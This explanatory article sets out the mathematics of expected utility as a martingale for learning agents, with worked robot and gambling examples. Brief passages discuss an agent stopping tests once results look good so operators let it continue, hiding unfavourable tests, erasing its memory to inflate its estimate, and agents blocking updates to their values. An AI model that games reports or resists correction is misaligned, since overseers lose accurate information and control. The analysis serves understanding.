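# Expected utility as a martingale: what bounded and unbounded rewards imply for an agent's stability

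## What it means for expected utility to be a martingale

A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given all the information available now, equals the present value. An example is a gambler's money over a run of fair bets. The total may rise or fall a long way, but whatever happened in earlier bets, its expected value after the next bet is the amount the gambler has now. A consistent forecaster's probabilities behave in the same way. If a weather office puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 60% but expects its forecast to average 70% tomorrow, it should raise the forecast to 70% today.

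An agent with a goal can calculate its expected utility at each step, which is its forecast of how well things will turn out by the measure of that goal. The forecast changes as the agent acts and observes, and under a few assumptions the sequence of forecasts is a martingale. Probability theorists have proved theorems about how far a martingale can move, when it must converge, and what anyone can gain by choosing when to stop. What these theorems guarantee for an agent depends on details such as whether its utility has an upper limit.

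### Agents, histories and beliefs

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from trial and feedback. An agent chooses an action, its environment returns an observation, and this repeats. The history after t steps, written h_t, is the list of all actions and observations up to that point. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) defines it as a function from histories to actions. In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) instead let the rule assign a probability to each action, and this broader definition is more useful. Because a policy depends on the whole history, it also covers how the agent learns. For example, an agent that plans to switch methods after two failures follows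 the same policy before and after the switch.

A utility function assigns a number to each complete history, including the part that has not happened yet. For example, it might assign 1 if the agent ever finishes its task and 0 otherwise. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives utility functions of this kind to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs an enormous class of computer-generated hypotheses about its environment.

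The agent also has beliefs, which are probabilities for the next observation after each history and action. These beliefs may be wrong, so *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* calls them the "environment model" and reserves "environment" for the real one. The probability of a finite history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the believed probability for each observation. A standard theorem, which Chatterjee and colleagues use, extends these probabilities to infinite histories in exactly one way.

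### The value estimate and the proof

A conditional expectation is the average of a quantity over the possibilities still open, each weighted by its probability. Before a die lands, the expected number is 3.5. If someone reports that the number is even, the open possibilities are 2, 4 and 6, and the expectation becomes 4. If the report is "odd", it becomes 3. Each report has probability one half, so the average of the two updated expectations is 3.5, the same as before the report. By the law of total expectation, this holds in general: the average of the updated expectations, weighted by the probability of each piece of news, equals the expectation before the news. *Martingales and the optional stopping theorem*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Sheffield, also introduces martingales in terms of information arriving in stages.

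Now fix a policy and let U stand for the utility of the complete history. The value estimate at step t is

M_t = E[U | h_t],

the expected utility given the history so far, on the supposition that the agent keeps to the policy. The proof that it is a martingale takes two lines:

E[M_{t+1} | h_t] = E[ E[U | h_{t+1}] | h_t ], by the definition of M_{t+1};

E[ E[U | h_{t+1}] | h_t ] = E[U | h_t] = M_t, by the law of total expectation.

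The law applies because h_{t+1} contains all of h_t plus one more action and observation. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their U is 1 when the robot succeeds and 0 when it fails, so M_t is the probability of success.

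Expected utility can be a martingale only if the expectation exists. In *Martingales*, another set of lecture slides, Samy T. includes a finite expected absolute value in the definition of a martingale. A bounded utility function always meets this condition, and an unbounded one may. For example, the number of heads before a fair coin first shows tails has no upper limit, but its expected value is 1. However, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves that for agents in the style of AIXI, under certain assumptions (one of which the paper describes as perhaps not so plausible), an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy, and therefore M_t, undefined.

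### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory robot has to thaw a frozen tissue sample and then read its DNA. Utility is 1 for a readable result and 0 otherwise. The robot believes that thawing will leave the sample clean with probability 0.8 and damaged with probability 0.2. Its policy is to always use a fast reading method, which works with probability 0.75 on a clean sample and 0.25 on a damaged one. Before thawing, the robot's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

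| Thawing | Reading | Probability | M_0 | M_1 | M_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | works | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1 |
| clean | fails | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0 |
| damaged | works | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1 |
| damaged | fails | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 |

At each stage, the current expected utility equals the average of its possible next values. At the start, M_1 will be 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 0.25 with probability 0.2, which averages to 0.65. If the sample is clean, M_2 will be 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.75. If the sample is damaged, the average is 0.25.

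The robot can be fairly sure that its estimate will be higher after the first step, thawing, because there is an 80% chance that the estimate rises by 0.10 and a 20% chance that it falls by 0.40. The estimate is still a martingale because the possible rise and fall balance exactly (0.08 each way), so the expected change is zero. The AI Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes the same balance for beliefs in general, where a small chance of strong evidence in one direction offsets a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

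### Better actions and upward drift

The martingale property holds when the agent follows the policy used to compute the estimate. Suppose the robot also has a slow reading method, which works with probability 0.90 on a clean sample and 0.50 on a damaged one. The sample comes out clean, so the estimate under the fast policy is 0.75. If the robot now uses the slow method instead, its next estimate will average 0.90. Anyone who knew the choice of method could have predicted this upward drift of 0.15.

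Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity. The advantage of an action is the expected utility of taking it and then following the policy, minus the expected utility of following the policy from the start:

A(h_t, a) = E[U | h_t, a] − M_t = E[M_{t+1} − M_t | h_t, a].

Zhao and colleagues derive the second equality and show that advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices. If the policy chose between the two methods by coin toss, the estimate with a clean sample would be 0.825, the slow method's advantage would be 0.075, and the fast method's would be −0.075. An action can therefore have a positive advantage even in an attempt that fails. For example, a robot that drops a hammer and then sensibly tries to pick it up has improved its chances, even if time runs out.

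Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use the same idea to account exactly for any single outcome. They treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature, and split the final result into the starting estimate, the advantages of the agent's actions (skill) and the advantages of nature's moves (luck). Suppose the sample thaws clean, the robot uses the slow method and the reading works. The estimate for the fast policy starts at 0.65. The clean thaw adds 0.10 of luck, choosing the slow method adds 0.15 of skill, and the successful reading adds the last 0.10 of luck, for a total of 1. Luck averages to zero whatever the agent does, but skill does so only when the agent follows the policy the estimate assumes, so any drift in the estimate comes from skill.

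The total gain from a better policy is therefore the expected sum of the advantages along the way, a result that Pan and Schölkopf credit to Kakade and Langford. A robot that always used the slow method would collect an advantage of 0.15 with probability 0.8 and 0.25 with probability 0.2, or 0.17 on average. This equals the difference between its expected utility of 0.82 and the fast policy's 0.65.

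### The optimal value can only leak away

The optimal value, written V*, is the highest expected utility that any policy could still reach from the present history. For the robot it starts at 0.82 and moves to 0.90 after a clean thaw or 0.50 after a damaged one. It is easy to confuse with M_t, and it obeys a different law. Whatever action a the agent takes,

E[V*(h_{t+1}) | h_t, a] ≤ V*(h_t),

because the right-hand side is already the maximum of the left-hand side over all possible actions. A sequence whose expected next value is at most its present value is a supermartingale, and V* is one under every policy, good or bad. When the robot uses the fast method on a clean sample, the optimal value goes from 0.90 to an average of 0.75. The missing 0.15 is gone, and the robot has no reason to expect luck to bring it back.

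An action that attains the maximum leaves the average unchanged and is said to conserve V*. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) prove that the optimal value, together with any rewards already collected, is a martingale exactly when, with probability one, the agent takes only conserving actions. Rieder (1976), in *On optimal policies and martingales in dynamic programming*, had already given martingale conditions for a policy to be optimal. Chatterjee and colleagues apply the idea to goals of reaching a target without first entering a forbidden region, such as flying an aircraft to its destination without a collision, where V* is the best available probability of arriving. Conserving value at every step does not guarantee success, which matters for an agent that can always put off acting.

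Predictable drift therefore means different things in the two sequences. A predictable fall in V* means that the agent is taking a suboptimal action. If the agent itself expects V* to rise, its beliefs must be inconsistent, because no action can raise V* in expectation. A predictable rise in M_t may only mean that the agent is doing better than the policy used to compute the estimate.

### Accumulated reward is something else again

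In much of reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step. A reward at step t is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step ten counts for about 0.35. The discounted total over a complete history is one possible utility function. In general, though, as the forum post *Utility versus Reward function* points out, an agent never "receives" utility along the way, even when it raises its expected utility by making good outcomes more likely.

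When utility is a sum of rewards, the value estimate is the rewards already collected plus the expected value of those still to come. Jia and Zhou (2021), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, show that this total is a martingale and that this property amounts to the Bellman equation, in which the value of the present situation equals the expected next reward plus the expected (and possibly discounted) value of the next situation.

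Neither part is a martingale alone. Suppose a contractor is certain to earn 10 on each of three days, with no discounting. The money in hand runs 0, 10, 20, 30, the money outstanding runs 30, 20, 10, 0, and the total stays at 30. In reinforcement learning, "value function" usually means only the outstanding part, so a value function can shrink towards the end of a task without any drift in the estimated total. Jia and Zhou also prove a converse, that a proposed value function is the true one if it has the right final payoff and adding the rewards so far makes it a martingale. A programmer can therefore test a learned value function by looking for drift in the total.

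### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is short, and most of its content sits in the assumptions.

The martingale property assumes that the agent has one consistent set of prior probabilities and updates them by conditioning on what it observes. People break this rule easily. The forum post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites Friedrich Spee's 1631 account of witch trials in which judges took both a prisoner's fear and her lack of fear as proof of guilt. A judge who will become more suspicious whatever he sees can predict that his estimate of her guilt will rise, so the estimate was too low before he looked.

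Philosophers have several arguments that a rational agent should obey the rule. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) develops two, based on coherence over time and the value of information, and adds an existing one based on expected accuracy. The coherence argument is the best known. It says that someone who plans to update in any other way will accept a series of bets that each look fair when offered but together are certain to lose money. Another forum post, *deriving conditional expected utility from pareto efficient*, starts from behaviour instead. It argues that if an agent never makes a decision that is worse than some alternative in every possible world, one can model it as using conditional expectations. These arguments are about how an agent ought to reason, so they don't establish whether any particular machine reasons that way.

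The martingale argument also requires the probabilities to add up to one. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter discuss interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance. If it is the chance of death, the beliefs become an ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, and the argument still works. If it is ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter use a more pessimistic kind of average, to which the two-line proof no longer applies.

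Memory matters because the law of total expectation requires each history to contain the one before. Suppose the robot's log records a clean sample, so its estimate is 0.75, but the robot knows that a fault will wipe the log before the reading starts. It can then predict that its next estimate will fall back to 0.65. After a bad thaw, an agent might consider wiping the log on purpose to raise its estimate from 0.25 back to 0.65. In the comments under *Utility versus Reward function*, one reader raises the case of an agent that erases its memory, and another replies that this helps only an agent whose aim is to believe that utility is high. An agent that maximises expected utility gains nothing, because raising the estimate doesn't improve the sample.

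Finally, the expectation in the proof uses the agent's own beliefs, so a mistaken agent's value estimate can be a martingale under those beliefs and still drift downwards under the true odds. If the real chance of a clean thaw is 0.5, an observer who knows this will predict that the robot's estimate falls from 0.65 to an average of 0.50. The robot, which puts the chance at 0.8, predicts no change on average.

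### Four meanings of stability

When an agent's expected utility is a martingale, its expectations have no drift. Calling an agent "stable" can refer to at least four properties, and the martingale property alone guarantees none of them.

- The agent's estimates settle. M_t approaches some final value and stops making large moves. The robot's estimate does so after two steps because nothing remains to learn, but in a task without an end it takes a theorem about convergence, with conditions of its own.
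- The agent's behaviour does not defeat its goal. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which waiting one more step always improves the prize, so that an agent which always takes the improvement never collects. Its estimate, if it knows its own policy, sits calmly at zero.
- The learning signals stay finite. This concerns the numbers that a trainer feeds to the agent, and they can misbehave when the goal does not: *Utility versus Reward function* constructs a bounded utility function whose translation into rewards grows without limit.
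- The agent has no wish to change its successor, whether that is its own later self or another system that takes over its work. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains why this is hard to arrange for an agent whose values are due for an update. Most values would lead it to block the update, because keeping its present values in place helps it to achieve what they favour, and an agent that learns its values on the job has plenty of chances to interfere.

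## A bounded goal: how far an agent's estimate can move

Many goals are either met or not. A search robot might have to recover an aircraft's flight recorder from the sea floor, with utility 1 if it brings the recorder up and 0 if it doesn't. Its value estimate M_t is then its probability of success. This estimate has no drift and must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much it can move in total, how often it can swing back and forth, and how likely it is ever to rise from near 0 to near 1.

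### A budget for changes of mind

A convenient measure of the robot's uncertainty is M_t(1 − M_t), the variance of its utility given the history so far. It is largest, at 0.25, when M_t is 0.5, and it is zero when the robot is certain either way. At every step the uncertainty falls, on average, by exactly the expected square of the move in the estimate:

E[(M_{t+1} − M_t)² | h_t] = M_t(1 − M_t) − E[M_{t+1}(1 − M_{t+1}) | h_t].

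To check this, expand both sides and use the martingale property to replace E[M_{t+1} | h_t] with M_t. Each side becomes E[M_{t+1}² | h_t] − M_t². Adding up the steps, the terms in the middle cancel, which leaves

E[sum of all (M_{t+1} − M_t)²] ≤ M_0(1 − M_0),

with equality if the robot eventually learns for certain whether it has succeeded.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates the equality with two fair coins and the hypothesis that both will land heads. The probability starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 1 or 0, so the squared moves add up to 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a total of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4. The laboratory robot from the earlier example starts at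 0.65, so its squared moves add up to 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 on average. Thawing the sample contributes an average of 0.04, and reading it contributes the other 0.1875.

For an estimate that starts at 0.5, the expected sum of squared moves is at most 0.25, the highest limit for any starting point. Each move of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such moves, over all time, is at most 25. The forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies the same arithmetic to forecasts of an AI catastrophe. A probability that goes up or down by one percentage point at a time takes an average of 2,500 moves to reach either 0% or 100% from 50%, 1,600 from 20%, and 99 from 1%.

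One reader replied that these averages can mislead. Starting at 1%, the first move has an even chance of taking the estimate to zero, where it stays, and the average of 99 comes from a few very long sequences. The reply also described a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, spread evenly over the next ten years, and who will see no other evidence. Each week without a catastrophe lowers the forecast by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The expected number of weeks with a move of more than one point is 0.5, because the only such move is the jump to 100% if the catastrophe happens. That jump accounts for almost all of the budget, which limits the expected total of the squared moves but not whether the evidence arrives gradually or all at once.

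A single run can exceed the average, but rarely by much. The total is never negative and averages at most 0.25, so the probability that it passes 5 is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff from 5 to 2.69 by also bounding the variance of the total, and to 2.07 with a more complicated proof. Their simulations suggest that the true figure is nearer 1.31. Such cutoffs let researchers test real forecasters for consistency without knowing what evidence they saw. No similar cutoff exists for too little movement in a single run, because a consistent forecaster can move from 50% to near certainty in tiny steps if the alternative at each step was a large but unlikely move the other way.

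Setting the budget requires knowing the range of the utility. For any utility between a and b, the variance of the utility replaces M_0(1 − M_0), and this variance can't exceed (b − a)²/4. If nobody knows the range, no sequence of estimates is suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of an expectation that moves from 0.01 to 0.99 and back many times. That would be extraordinary if the outcome had to be 0 or 1, but it can be quite ordinary if the outcome could be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000.

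### Long shots rarely come to look certain

If the search robot starts with a 1% chance of success, the probability that its estimate ever reaches 90% is at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. In general,

P(M_t ≥ c for some t) ≤ M_0 / c.

This is a maximal inequality. Jean Ville published the general version, for martingales that never go below zero, in 1939. The proof for a yes-or-no goal is short. When the estimate first reaches 90%, the probability of success from there is at least 90%, so at least nine tenths of the histories that reach 90% end in success. Those successes have a total probability of at most 1%, the robot's overall chance of success. The histories that reach 90% therefore have a total probability of at most 1% divided by 0.9, or about 1.1%.

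The same argument bounds the chance of a large fall, because 1 − M_t is also a martingale between 0 and 1. An estimate that starts at 99% has at most about a 1.1% chance of ever falling to 10%.

The bound also limits how often a high estimate is followed by failure. An estimate that starts at 50% reaches 90% with probability at most 5/9. At most a tenth of those histories end in failure, so the probability of reaching 90% and then failing is at most 1/18. Since half of all histories fail, the estimate reached 90% in at most one failure in nine. If an operator watches many robots and sees far more than a tenth of the 90% estimates end in failure, the robots' beliefs are probably wrong.

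### Swings, and why the estimate settles

An upcrossing is a rise from at or below one level to at or above a higher one. Joseph Doob's upcrossing inequality implies that the expected number of upcrossings from 0.2 to 0.8 over all time is at most one third.

The proof uses a hypothetical trader and a ticket that pays 1 if the robot succeeds. The ticket's price is always M_t. The trader buys a ticket when the price is 0.2 or lower, sells it when the price next reaches 0.8 or higher, and repeats. Each completed rise earns at least 0.6. Because the price is a martingale, the trader's expected profit is zero, so losses must balance these gains on average. The trader can lose money only on a ticket still held at the end, which cost at most 0.2. So 0.6 times the expected number of rises is at most 0.2.

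Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, state a version of the bound that replaces the 0.2 with the estimate's average final shortfall below 0.2. If a robot starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the outcome, half of the histories end at 0, a shortfall of 0.2, and the rest end at 1, with no shortfall. The average shortfall is 0.1, so the bound drops to one sixth.

Repeated swings are even less likely. By the maximal inequality, an estimate at 0.2 has at most a 1/4 chance of climbing to 0.8. An estimate at 0.8 also has at most a 1/4 chance of falling back to 0.2, because it has a ceiling as well as a floor. Each further round trip therefore has a probability of at most 1/16. If a martingale has a floor but no ceiling, the bound on climbs still holds, but the bound on falls does not. Leike and Hutter call these falls "free" because such a martingale can be constructed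 so that every fall is almost sure to be completed.

They also consider alternating moves in the estimate that aren't tied to fixed levels, such as a fall of at least α, then a rise of at least α, and so on, starting in either direction. The expected number of these moves is at most 1/α, so at most two when α is 0.5. Ernest Davis had shown that the probability of 2k or more of them is at most ((1 − α)/(1 + α)) to the power 2k, and that this bound cannot be improved. When α is 0.5, the probability is at most 1/9 for two or more moves and at most 1/81 for four or more.

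The upcrossing inequality also implies that the estimate settles. If a sequence between 0 and 1 doesn't converge, it must rise infinitely often from below some level to above a higher one, and the two levels can always be fractions. For any given pair of fractions, the expected number of rises is finite, so the probability of infinitely many is zero. There are only countably many pairs of fractions, and a countable union of events with probability zero also has probability zero. Therefore M_t converges with probability 1, which is the bounded case of Doob's martingale convergence theorem.

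The limit of the estimate depends on what the agent can observe. If the complete history determines whether the goal was met, M_t converges to the actual utility with probability 1, by Lévy's zero–one law. This holds even if no single observation proves success. For example, a beacon that has to transmit for ever can never finish its task, but if it never fails, its estimated chance of lasting for ever approaches 1.

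Some goals concern facts that the agent will never observe. A robot might have to seal a canister of waste and bury it where nobody will look again. If the seal is sound with probability 0.9 given everything the robot will ever see, its estimate of the utility settles at 0.9, although the actual utility is either 0 or 1. A variance of 0.09 remains permanently.

There is also no fixed time by which an agent's estimate must settle, and the agent may keep changing its decisions while it does. Leike and Hutter give an example in which an agent compares two hypotheses, P and Q, about a stream of data. Suppose that P is true, that the data never become completely predictable under it, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Leike and Hutter construct a Q whose probability, with a chance as close to 1 as one likes, rises above one half and falls below it infinitely often, by smaller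 and smaller amounts, as it converges to one half. An agent that always acts on the more likely hypothesis would switch between P and Q forever. Leike and Hutter draw this conclusion for the minimum description length principle, a method that picks the hypothesis giving the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

### Planning to be convinced

An agent can have a reason to want a high estimate, for example if its operators will let it continue only when it reports a 90% chance of success. It could then run test after test and stop as soon as the results look good.

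A rule of this kind is a stopping time, because it decides when to stop using only what the agent has observed so far. The optional stopping theorem says that for a bounded martingale and any stopping time τ,

E[M_τ] = M_0.

Here M_τ is the estimate when the tests stop, or the value it settles on if they never stop. On average, the agent's final estimate equals its starting estimate, whatever rule the agent uses.

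We can see why by freezing the estimate at the stopping time τ. The frozen sequence is still a martingale, because each step is either an ordinary step, which averages to zero, or no step at all. Its expected value at any fixed time is therefore M_0. As time passes, the frozen estimate approaches M_τ, and because it always lies between 0 and 1, its expected value approaches that of M_τ, which must therefore also be M_0. Without a bound, a tiny probability of an enormous value can keep the two expected values apart, which is why a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss appears to beat a fair game.

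Take an agent that starts at 50% and keeps testing until its estimate reaches either 90% or 0. Its chance of reaching 90% is at most 5/9, and if it does so without overshooting, the average is 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 0.5. So the agent can arrange a better than even chance of a favourable report, but it then has a 4/9 chance of ending at zero. The favourable report is also honest, because operators who share the agent's prior and see all the tests should put the chance of success at 90% too, even if they know the agent was waiting for that number. If the agent hid its unfavourable tests, the operators could rightly object that they were missing some of the evidence.

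Tests can still be worth running, because their results may point the robot to a better place to search and raise its chance of success. But if the robot's policy is to use the results this way, M_0 already includes the expected benefit.

Statisticians call the general problem "reasoning to a foregone conclusion." In a 1996 paper with that title, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked whether someone who updates by Bayes' rule could choose a hypothesis and design an experiment that is certain to raise its probability. This is impossible under the standard axioms. The average of the possible later probabilities equals the present one, so they can't all be higher.

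They also found that a foregone conclusion becomes possible without countable additivity, the standard axiom that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Some statisticians, following Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists of possibilities.

For example, suppose the agent gives a hypothesis probability 1/2, and the experiment will reveal a positive whole number. If the hypothesis is true, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If it is false, every number is equally likely, so each has probability 0. Countable additivity rules this out, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, not 1, but finite additivity allows it. Whatever number appears, it had a positive probability if the hypothesis is true and probability 0 if it is false. The agent therefore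 knows before it looks that it will become certain of the hypothesis, even though it still gives the hypothesis probability 1/2.

Kadane and his co-authors point out that such an agent might rationally pay not to see the result of a free experiment. Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, analyses an example of this and calls its conclusion only "seemingly paradoxical". An agent with a finite number of possible actions and observations at each step avoids the problem if it uses the standard, countably additive extension of its beliefs to infinite histories.

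### Wrong beliefs and untried actions

All the numbers so far are probabilities under the agent's own beliefs. The more probability the agent initially gave to the true hypothesis, the more of this protection remains in the real world.

Suppose the agent's prior is a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the environment, and the true one has weight w. If the agent assigns an event probability p, the event's true probability is at most p/w, because the true hypothesis alone contributes w times the true probability to p. The 1.1% limit on the chance that a long shot's estimate ever reaches 90% becomes 11% if w is 0.1. If w is 0.01, the limit is over 100% and useless. The estimate still settles whenever w is positive, because the agent gives probability zero to its failing to settle, and the true probability of that must then be zero too. If the agent gives the true hypothesis no weight, none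 of these guarantees carries over.

An estimate can settle on the wrong number. For an agent with discounted, bounded rewards, there is a further guarantee called on-policy value convergence. *Exploration Potential* (2016) defines it to mean that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value (the expected reward still to come) converges to the true value with probability 1 under the true environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, proves that a Bayesian mixture has this property if the true environment is among its hypotheses.

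The guarantee covers only the policy that the agent follows. A robot that always takes the left-hand tunnel will learn how good that tunnel is, but it may stay wrong about the other one forever.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad this can be for AIXI. They take any policy that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing, and add a hypothesis to AIXI's usual mixture. The hypothesis makes the same predictions as the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but it predicts that the first departure will lead to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. This hypothesis gets weight 1/2, and the old mixture gets weight ε/2, where ε is a small number.

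While the agent obeys, the hell hypothesis and the old mixture predict the same observations, so the probability the agent gives to hell stays at 1/(1 + ε). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are scaled to the same range, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because it is worth nothing if hell is real. The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than ε from it. With ε = 0.05, the agent remains about 95% sure of hell, expects at most 0.048 from disobeying, and keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.05 from that.

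The earlier theorems do not prevent this. The agent's belief in hell is constant, so it is a martingale that has already converged and uses none of its variance budget. The agent's estimate of the value of doing nothing may be perfectly accurate. Its mistake is about an action it never takes, and bounding the rewards does not correct it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls an earlier conjecture that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment. The conjecture is false, because AIXI can fail to do so under a bad prior. The proofs use artificial priors, so they do not show that a typical prior would trap the agent. However, AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a reference computer on which to run its hypotheses, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight to which choice is natural. They suggest making the agent explore more than its prior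 recommends, or making it optimistic about what it hasn't tried. Either would lead it to test whether the actions it fears lead to hell, at the risk of ending up there.

### Probability that goes missing

A second difficulty for AIXI is that some of its hypotheses leave some probability unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter describe a small "perilous" environment in which interpreting this missing probability as death rather than ignorance makes a large difference.

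The agent has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a 1/2 chance of stopping before giving any reward. The reward at step t has weight (1/2)^t, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

Always taking action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Under the death reading, an agent that always takes action 2 collects its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on. The value of that policy is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the cautious policy of always taking action 1 is better.

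On the ignorance reading, the missing probability could belong to any continuation, and Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst one. The worst reward in this environment is 1, not 0. An agent that always takes action 2 therefore assumes a reward of 2 at every step until the predictions stop and 1 at every step afterwards. Its total is 1 if they stop at the first step, 1.5 if they stop at the second, 1.75 if they stop at the third, and so on. Weighting these totals by their probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives 4/3, so the risky policy is now better.

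| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The pessimistic calculation produces the bolder agent because it assumes that the agent survives. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree whenever no reward is negative and a reward of zero is possible. The worst continuation is then a reward of zero forever, which has the same value as death.

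Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of dying, and they do not think ignorance alone justifies pessimism. The most common alternative is to rescale the predictions at each step so that they add up to one. Like the death interpretation, rescaling gives the agent an ordinary probability distribution, so the bounds on how far its estimate can move apply. But they see no canonical way to share out the missing probability, and different ways can give different estimates.

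For a yes-or-no goal, whether the death reading and the worst-case reading agree depends on the goal. They agree for the search robot, which fails if it dies before recovering the flight recorder and also fails in the worst continuation of an unfinished search. They can disagree about a goal such as never damaging the wreck. A robot that dies with the wreck intact has arguably succeeded, but in the worst continuation it damages the wreck later and fails. On the death reading, such a robot could have a reason to end its own existence early. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the related problem of suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards, for which death counts as a reward of zero and is therefore an improvement.

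## A bettor with no upper limit on utility

Many goals have no upper limit. An agent might value money, proofs of theorems or years of human life, and always prefer more. Its utility is then unbounded, and most of the guarantees that hold for a yes-or-no goal no longer follow. Games of chance give the simplest examples of what can go wrong.

### A fair game with a certain profit

Erdil (2022), in *Optional stopping*, describes a game in which a bettor wins $1 each time a fair coin lands heads, loses $1 each time it lands tails, and may stop at any time. A bettor with unlimited credit who plays until they are X dollars ahead will reach that goal with probability 1, whether X is one or a million.

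To see why, let p(D) be the probability of eventually getting X ahead when the running total is D. The next flip is fair, so p(D) is the average of p(D − 1) and p(D + 1), which means that below X the values of p lie on a straight line. The line equals 1 at X, and if it sloped down as D fell, it would eventually drop below zero, which a probability can't do. So the line is flat, and p(D) is 1 for every D below X.

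There is also an apparent proof that no plan can make a profit. The profit is a sum with one term for each flip, equal to the flip's payoff if the bettor is still playing and zero otherwise. The bettor decides whether to play before seeing the flip, so each term has an expected value of zero, and infinitely many zeros add up to zero.

The last step wrongly assumes that the expectation of an infinite sum equals the sum of the expectations. This is true of finite sums, and it holds for infinite ones if the absolute values of all the partial sums stay below a single random quantity whose expectation is finite (the dominated convergence theorem). In this game the absolute value of the running total never exceeds the number of flips, T, so the expected profit is zero for any plan with a finite expected T. The plan to get X ahead fails this condition. The probability that it takes exactly k flips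 shrinks only about as fast as 1/k^(3/2), so the average number of flips is infinite, even when X is 1 and half of all games end at the first flip.

The stakes must also stay bounded, because a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss is certain to make a profit, and needs only two rounds on average to do so.

A credit limit brings the average profit back to zero. A bettor who stops at $1 ahead or $99 behind wins $1 with probability 0.99 and loses $99 with probability 0.01. As the limit increases, the possible loss becomes larger but less likely, and with no limit its probability is zero.

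The bettor's running total is the value of stopping now, which is different from the estimated value of following the plan. If utility equals the final total, that estimate is X throughout, because a bettor with unlimited credit who is a million dollars behind will still finish X ahead. The conclusion of the optional stopping theorem holds for the estimate but not for the total.

### Double or nothing

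Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit of wealth and can repeatedly stake everything on a 60% chance of doubling it. If it loses a round, it has nothing left and the game is over.

| Rounds | Chance of not being broke | Wealth if not broke | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 32 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1,024 | 6.19 |
| 20 | 0.004% | 1,048,576 | 38.3 |
| 50 | about 8 in a trillion | about 10^15 | about 9,100 |

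If the agent's utility equals its wealth w, playing another round has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2w = 1.2w, while stopping has a utility of w. Since 1.2w exceeds w at every positive level of wealth, the agent accepts every round and goes broke with probability 1.

This game has no best plan, because stopping after n rounds is worth 1.2^n, which grows without limit, but never stopping is worth nothing. An agent that knows it will never stop values the game at zero from the start. 1.2w is the value of playing one more round and then stopping, which the agent never does.

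Now suppose that utility equals wealth up to 1,024 and stays at 1,024 above that. With 512 units, the agent values another round at 0.6 × 1,024 = 614.4, so it plays. With 1,024 units, another round is still worth only 614.4, so it stops. The cap doesn't make the agent cautious before that point, and the agent still goes broke 99.4% of the time.

An agent with utility w/(1 + w), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, behaves very differently. It plays another round only if

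0.6 × 2w/(1 + 2w) > w/(1 + w),

which simplifies to w < 1/4. Starting with 1 unit, it refuses the first round. Starting with 0.01, it plays until it has 0.32 or nothing. So a bound limits how far an agent will go, but the shape of the utility below the bound determines how much risk it takes on the way.

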